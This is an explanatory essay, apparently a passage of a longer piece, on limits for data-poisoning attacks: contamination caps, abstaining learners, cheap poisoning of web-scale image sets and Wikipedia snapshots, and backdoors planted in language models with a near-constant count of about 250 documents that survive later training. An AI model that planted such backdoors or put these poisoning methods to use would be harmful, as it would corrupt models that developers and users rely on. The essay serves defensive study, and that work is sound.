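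A second, more realistic attacker sees only the stream so far, injects points at positions fixed in advance, and wants the classifier to do badly on clean examples throughout the stream. The clean examples that arrive between the injected ones can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues give two cases in which the attacker injects one point for every ten clean ones and the only defence is the limit on input length.

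In the first example, clean inputs are +1 or −1 and the label is the sign. The classifier has only one weight, which every clean example corrects, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. The second example has 10,000 features, and each clean input is +1 or −1 in one feature and zero in the rest. The label is again the sign. A clean example corrects only one weight, while an injected example can push all 10,000 slightly the wrong way. With probability above 99%, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The same mass cap can therefore allow very different amounts of damage, depending on how much the classifier learns from each clean example.

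Their experiments followed the same pattern. The attacker supplied 10% of a stream of 400 or 1,000 examples from one of four datasets: breast tumour measurements, handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, and film reviews. The classifier made the fewest errors on the tumour data, which have only nine features, and the most on the film reviews. When defences were weak, the attacker caused more errors on the reviews than there were injected examples.

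The slab filter was the most effective defence on every dataset, and the limit on input length was the least effective. The slab filter had an advantage in these experiments because the attacker could not move the filter's centres. A filter usually worked best if it kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, since a stricter one slowed learning and a looser one let the attack progress quickly. The experiments did not include the labelling oracle.

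### Any number of injected points, with truthful labels

The cap protects the web detector because clean points keep moving the centre back. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) drops the cap and lets the attacker inject as many inputs as he wants, but it assumes that every label is correct and allows the learner to decline to answer.

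Their model starts with a clean distribution over inputs and a true rule f*, which belongs to a known class of rules. The learner does not know f*. Each of T rounds then has four steps:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject, without seeing the clean input that would otherwise arrive.
2. If he injects, he picks any input he likes. If not, the input comes from the clean distribution.
3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
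4. The learner receives the true label.

The learner's total error is its misclassification error plus its abstention error. Misclassification error is the number of wrong answers on clean or injected inputs. Abstention error is the number of clean inputs on which the learner abstained. Abstaining on an injected input adds no error.

Both counts are necessary. A learner that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but its abstention error equals the number of clean inputs. A learner that never abstains may be wrong in every round, even if a very simple rule generates the labels.

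For example, suppose a message is spam if a measurement x between 0 and 1 is above an unknown threshold. After some labelled examples, the threshold must lie in the gap between the highest legitimate value and the lowest spam value. The attacker injects the midpoint of this gap. If the threshold could be anywhere in the gap, the learner can only guess the midpoint's label. The correct label halves the gap, and the attacker injects the new midpoint. If he can also choose each label after the learner guesses, as long as some threshold fits all the labels, he can make every guess wrong indefinitely. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an attacker can force in this way, is infinite.

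Abstention solves the problem for thresholds. The learner answers outside the gap, where the label is certain, and abstains inside it, so it never gives a wrong answer. If only clean inputs arrive, the t-th one falls in the gap only if it is the closest so far to the threshold on its own side, which happens with probability at most 2/t. Over 10,000 clean inputs, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 20 times on average. Injected inputs cannot raise this average, because they are correctly labeled and can only narrow the gap.

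### Guessing where a mistake is informative

Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain does not work for every class of rules. Suppose exactly one text is spam, and the learner has to find out which. This class also has a VC dimension of 1, but any text the learner has not seen might be spam, so a learner that abstained whenever it was unsure would abstain on almost all new mail. A better learner calls every message legitimate until the spam text turns up, and makes at most one mistake.

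Goel and colleagues therefore design learners that answer when a mistake would rule out many of the remaining rules, so they cannot make many such mistakes. The learners abstain when either label would leave a lot of uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by the probability that the remaining rules can still label a few inputs drawn from the clean distribution in every possible way. For a single input, this is the probability that the remaining rules disagree about it. In the threshold example, it is the probability that a clean input falls in the gap.

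A learner with access to the distribution of clean inputs can compute this measure directly. Otherwise, it must estimate the measure from past inputs without being able to identify which ones the attacker chose, so the guarantees are weaker. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Distribution of clean inputs | Class of rules | Total error over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Any with VC dimension d | d² log T |
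| Unknown | Any with VC dimension 1 | √(T log T) |
| Unknown | Rectangles in d dimensions | d√(T log T) |

A rectangle rule gives a message one label if each of its d measurements lies between a lower and an upper limit, and the other label otherwise. The results for unknown distributions do not cover linear filters in general, since even the class of linear filters that use two word counts has a VC dimension of 3.

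Without injection, a learner's mistakes typically grow in proportion to d log T. Unlimited injection therefore raises the guaranteed bound on mistakes by a factor of only about d when the distribution is known. The bound rises more when the distribution is unknown. For a million rounds, log T is about 14, while √(T log T) is about 3,700, or 0.4% of the rounds.

However, T includes the injected rounds. If the attacker supplies 99% of the million inputs, only 10,000 are clean, and 3,700 errors could affect more than a third of them. The attacker's volume therefore still matters in this case, although the error grows far more slowly than the number of injected inputs. Volume matters much less when the distribution is known, because log T hardly grows.

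Like the earlier bounds on average error, these limit only the total and do not protect any particular message.

### What takes the place of the cap

Several assumptions together make the cap unnecessary. The most important is that labels are truthful, so an injected example can never contradict a clean one. This rules out the earlier attack, which used copied messages with reversed labels. The attacker can still choose unhelpful or confusing inputs, but the learner can limit the harm by abstaining. Another assumption is that the attacker cannot suppress a clean input after seeing it, so he cannot hide a rare kind of message from the learner.

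The model also assumes that one rule in the class is right about every input. Even honest disagreement breaks this assumption, for instance if one employee considers a newsletter spam and another wants to read it. The strongest guarantee also requires knowing the distribution of clean inputs, which a company could estimate only from data the attacker has not touched.

Truthful labels are plausible if the attacker has no influence over the labelling. A doctor may later learn the correct diagnosis from a laboratory test, and a security firm may run a suspicious program in isolation to see what it does. Truthful labels are much less plausible if the people who supply the data also supply the labels. A spammer can open accounts with a mail provider and report good messages as spam or his own as legitimate, and someone who publishes pictures on the web can give them false captions. The web detector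 has no true labels. It treats every request it accepts as harmless, and the greedy attack exploits this.

Correct labels may also be too expensive to obtain for every input. Goel and colleagues note that when the distribution is known, their approach can work even if the learner receives no label after abstaining. This reduces labelling, but someone still has to decide what happens to the messages the filter abstains on. If an attacker sends a million strange messages and the filter abstains on all of them, those abstentions don't count as errors in the model, but the company has a million messages to review, with its customers' genuine mail mixed in.

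## How a value for the cap is justified

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume a contamination share, such as 30 messages in 1,030. A company relying on one needs a reason to believe that figure. It might argue that the attacker cannot write to more of the data, that adding more points would cost him more than he would gain, or that someone would notice a larger injection. Theorists have another reason to assume a cap, since they cannot prove a useful guarantee without one.

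### Access to the data source

Suppose 970 of every 1,000 training messages come from senders whose identity a company has verified, and the other 30 come from anyone who writes to a public address. Unverified senders then supply at most 3% of the training data, however rich or well informed they are. This assumes that the company knows where each message came from and that an attacker cannot take over a verified source.

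The second premise can fail after the company has checked the source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens with collections of captioned images. Many of these datasets are too large to distribute, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. In the meantime, some of the domains expire. An attacker who buys one of them can put new images at the listed addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets those images.

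In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale, then ranked those by images per dollar. They found that $60 would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or 0.01% of COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired. The buyer would control the images but not the captions, and so would also face a location constraint.

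Wikipedia is open to a different attack, even though its editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. Language-model developers often train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process reads articles in a documented order. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical language-model training corpus.

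Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the ten image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, so users can check that an image is the one the maintainer indexed. Carlini and colleagues also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool and notified Wikipedia of the snapshot problem. The prices from 2022 therefore no longer apply where users check the hashes. But the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized, and it doesn't protect against images that were already malicious when the maintainer indexed them. Text from the open web is still exposed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work which found that planted content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

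Limited access is a strong justification for a cap when the data comes from a closed source with good records. On the open web, anyone can publish, so considering access can show how much an attacker would have to spend to control a given share of the data, but it sets no firm upper limit on that share.

### What another point costs the attacker

If each injected point costs the attacker k dollars and success is worth V dollars to him, he will not buy more than V/k points, because beyond that number he loses money even if the attack is certain to work. A spammer who pays $2 for each message that gets into the training data and expects to earn $60 will buy at most 30. Dividing this number by the size of the training set gives the cap as a share.

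*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) models how cost affects the decision to attack at all. Vehicles use federated learning to train a classifier that recognizes false safety messages, with each vehicle training on its own data and sharing only the resulting model. The attacker has compromised a fixed number of vehicles and decides whether to poison their data. His attack succeeds with probability r_A if there is no defence and r_D if there is one. His payoff is this probability minus the cost of attacking, c_A, so certain success is worth 1 before the cost is subtracted.

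If c_A is greater than r_A, attacking leaves the attacker worse off, even when the system is undefended. With the invented values r_A = 0.6, r_D = 0.2 and a defence cost of 0.1, the equilibrium depends on the attacker's cost as follows.

| Cost of attacking | What the attacker does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Always attacks | Always defends |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Attacks 25% of the time | Defends with a probability that falls as the cost rises |
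| Above 0.6 | Never attacks | Never defends |

If success is worth $10,000, the attacker gives up once an attack costs more than $6,000. Below $6,000, raising the cost of an attack may not reduce attacks. In the middle row, the attacker must attack just often enough to make the defender indifferent between defending and not. That frequency is the cost of the defence divided by r_A − r_D, or 0.1/0.4 = 25%, so it does not depend on the attacker's own cost. If the attacker's cost rises from 0.3 to 0.5, he still attacks 25% of the time, while the defender defends 25% of the time instead of 75%.

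This threshold determines whether an attack takes place, but it does not limit the number of injected points, because the number of compromised vehicles is fixed. Limiting the number of points requires a cost that rises with each one, and the attacker has to weigh the total cost against the total gain. In the earlier example of a filter with a single threshold, 30 messages at x = 0.529 moved the threshold but 28 would have had no effect, so an attacker who weighed each message separately would never start.

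The argument is weakest where the company has to guess how much success is worth to the attacker. Forty thousand images for $60 is about 0.15 cents each, and a government or a criminal group might consider even a much higher price trivial. An attacker who already controls a network of hijacked accounts may pay almost nothing for extra points.

### Whether anyone would notice

A company that receives a steady volume of mail might expect to notice a sudden increase. Suppose about 1,000 messages arrive independently each week. The weekly total then has a standard deviation of about 32, so 30 extra messages would not stand out but 300 would. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would allow about 95 injected messages in a typical week, a contamination share of 8.7%. For a company with a million messages a week, the same rule would allow 3,000, or 0.3%.

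The larger company gets the lower share only because independent arrivals average out, but real mail comes in bursts, for instance when a customer launches a campaign. If weekly volume ordinarily varies by 5% whatever the company's size, an alarm at three times that variation allows an injection ratio of about 15%. An attacker can also spread messages over many weeks and accounts. The reliability of the cap therefore depends on how accurately the company models ordinary traffic.

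Inspecting the content could catch smaller injections, but only if the injected points look unusual. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained language models on answers written to convey a liking for something, such as the United Kingdom, after removing explicit mentions of it. They tested a defence under very favourable conditions, telling another language model exactly what the attack was and having it examine each example three times. They removed every example it flagged even once, but models trained on the remaining data still acquired the liking.

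Detection justifies a cap only for kinds of injection that the company has shown it can catch before training. The company could test this by planting harmless messages of its own and counting how many its checks miss.

### The need for a limit

The last argument is theoretical. If the attacker can supply half of the data, no learner can do better than guess in the worst case, as the example of copied messages with reversed labels shows. Some limit is therefore necessary unless the model includes other strong assumptions, such as truthful labels, which allowed unlimited injection.

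*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) studies pessimistic bilevel models, which are leader-follower games where the learner picks a classifier and the adversary then alters the data in response. If several responses are equally good for the adversary, the learner is assumed to face the worst one. Earlier models of this type did not restrict the alterations, so the adversary's best response to a spam filter could be a message so garbled that it no longer advertised anything. No spammer would send such a message, and a filter trained to resist it may do badly on real mail. Benfield and colleagues restrict how the adversary can change the data, and their model performed better on average than the existing approach.

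The experiments support limiting how far the data can move, which is closer to a location constraint than to a mass cap. This limit gives no value for the number of injected points.

Theory alone can give only conditional values. By Kearns and Li's result, a company can achieve an error below 5% only if the contamination share is below about 4.76%. The company needs a separate argument, from access, cost or detection, that the attacker's share is that low. Choosing a cap of 3% because the resulting guarantee looks acceptable would be circular.

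### A near-constant number of documents

A cap on the poisoned share of the training data assumes that this share is a sensible measure of an attacker's strength. For backdoors in language models, Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Pretraining is training on general text, before a model learns to follow instructions. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. With three repetitions of each combination, this made 72 models.

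Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

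The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The shares below for the two middle model sizes are calculated from that total and the 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Ranking these attacks by their share of the training data would put them in the wrong order. An attack with 100 poisoned documents fails on the smallest model, where they make up about 0.0014% of the training data. An attack with 250 documents works on the largest model, even though they make up only about a ninth of that share.

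Souly and colleagues also poisoned an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

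The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples to plant the language switch. In each case, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

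With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. A formula fitted to the results gives the success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n as

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The number required grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for datasets far outside the range they tested.

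The count is probably nearly constant because the trigger lies in a region with no clean data, so nothing there competes with the injected documents. A reader's comment on the post by Draganov and colleagues uses this point to explain why the attack in the post behaves differently. That attack aims to change a model's opinions in general, and ordinary examples counteract the change. Draganov and colleagues report that the attack's strength depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, since 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. This comparison is weak evidence by itself. It shows that doubling the count made no difference when the poisoned share stayed at 40%, but it doesn't show what happens when the share falls.

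### Does the backdoor last?

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 analysis of hidden compromises in AI agents, points out two limits of the result. The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than a behavior such as stealing data, and the largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The analysis accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents would be enough for a complex attack on a leading commercial model.

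After pretraining, developers also train a model to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this stage. In a simplified test, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. These results may overstate how well ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor, because the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour directly. Continued training on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly.

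*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning about 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%). The attack worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor during pretraining and found that it could survive further training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then used clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. In the strongest version of the attack, at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

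With a weaker trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at a share of 0.1%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. It suggests that an attack on an agent needs many more than 250 documents to work reliably if it has to survive later training. Every model saw the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus determines success.

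### When clean data strengthen the poison

A smaller share of poisoned examples is not always safer, even when the poisoned examples themselves stay the same. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written without the instruction, in response to prompts that did not mention Michael, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned him and never otherwise.

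One proposed explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every training example mentions Michael, the data doesn't show whether the hidden tendency is tied to the name or to the task of listing numbers. Clean examples of the same task indicate that it is tied to the name. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German response rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and highest, at 59%, when 30% were.

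An attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to be effective. In a related experiment with about 20,000 clean examples, adding 600 poisoned ones produced the planted behaviour in 77% of responses to the trigger, while adding 100 produced it in about 8%.

These results are consistent with the worst-case bounds, because an attacker with a larger allowance can fill part of it with clean examples, which makes his best attack at least as strong as one made with a smaller allowance. But the results undermine the common practice of testing suspicious data by training a model on it alone. Even if that test shows no harm, the same data could still be harmful in a larger, mostly clean dataset.

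### Average damage follows the share

A share remains useful when the concern is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of randomly poisoned text and compared them with clean models of the same size. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

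If the training loss changed smoothly with ε and the clean model were at its minimum, the exponent a would usually be 2. A small ε shifts the model by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. Halving ε would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so this account is incomplete.

Halder and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. A learner that limits the influence of rare, extreme examples also limits the influence of the poison, but it loses some genuine information. In their simplified model, the damage scales as the poisoned share raised to an exponent that depends on q, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful. For q = 3, halving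 the share reduces the damage by about a third in the first case and 60% in the second. The model is much simpler than a language model, but it shows why the benefit of a lower cap may depend on how much data the learner has.

### Certificates stated in counts

Some defences guarantee that an individual answer will stay the same under up to a stated number of changes to the training set. One is the vote described earlier among classifiers trained on separate groups of messages, which Levine and Feizi call Deep Partition Aggregation. If 850 of the 1,000 classifiers label a message legitimate, up to 349 injections cannot change the answer, because the vote would be at worst 501 to 499.

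The company can calculate this number from the data it has, even if that data is already poisoned. If the attacker injected no more than 349 messages, removing them would not change the answer either. The filter-based certificate required a dataset known to be clean. The number also varies by message, and one whose label wins by only 510 votes to 490 is safe against 9 injections. The company still needs an argument from access, cost or detection to decide whether 349 or 9 is more than a real attacker would inject.

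Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input accurately, then with N training examples no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Their reasoning is that when N/n training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains about one poisoned example, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs. The attacker in their model knows the clean distribution and can both insert and remove examples.

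For a company with 10,000 messages, this gives a limit of about 200 injected messages for a message that takes 50 examples to classify, and about 10 for one that takes 1,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor. Wang and colleagues prove it for several simple problems but not in general. If it is true, voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that each classifier learns efficiently from its group. Wang and colleagues also improved how the classifiers used their data, which doubled the number of injections the scheme could tolerate on one set of small photographs and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without a loss of accuracy.

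For a fixed task, N/n grows with the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough at every size they tested. The two results are compatible because the conjecture describes the best possible defence and the experiments used ordinary training. To close the gap by guaranteeing a yes-or-no answer against 250 injected documents, a developer would need to split the training data among at least 501 separate models, even if they all agreed. With 260 billion tokens, each model would get about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

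### Choosing a share, a count or a budget

The right unit depends on what limits the attacker and on what kind of harm the company wants to prevent.

| Unit | When it fits | Evidence for its value |
|---|---|---|
| Share | The harm is a rise in average error, or the attacker controls part of a source that grows with the dataset | Records of where the data came from |
| Count | The attacker wants to control inputs that are rare in clean data, or a defence certifies individual answers | Experiments with planted examples, or the margin of a vote |
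| Budget | Points have a price and the attacker's means are limited | Prices of accounts, domains or other ways into the data |

A company may need more than one of these. Suppose a developer concludes from good records that outsiders wrote at most 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens. That is a strict cap for average error, but it allows about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, more than 600 times the number in their successful attack. Ruling out 250 documents would require a cap below 0.00016%, and a corpus ten times as large would need a cap ten times lower. If an attacker can insert only 250 documents, adding clean text reduces their share and further limits the average damage, but it may do nothing to stop the backdoor.
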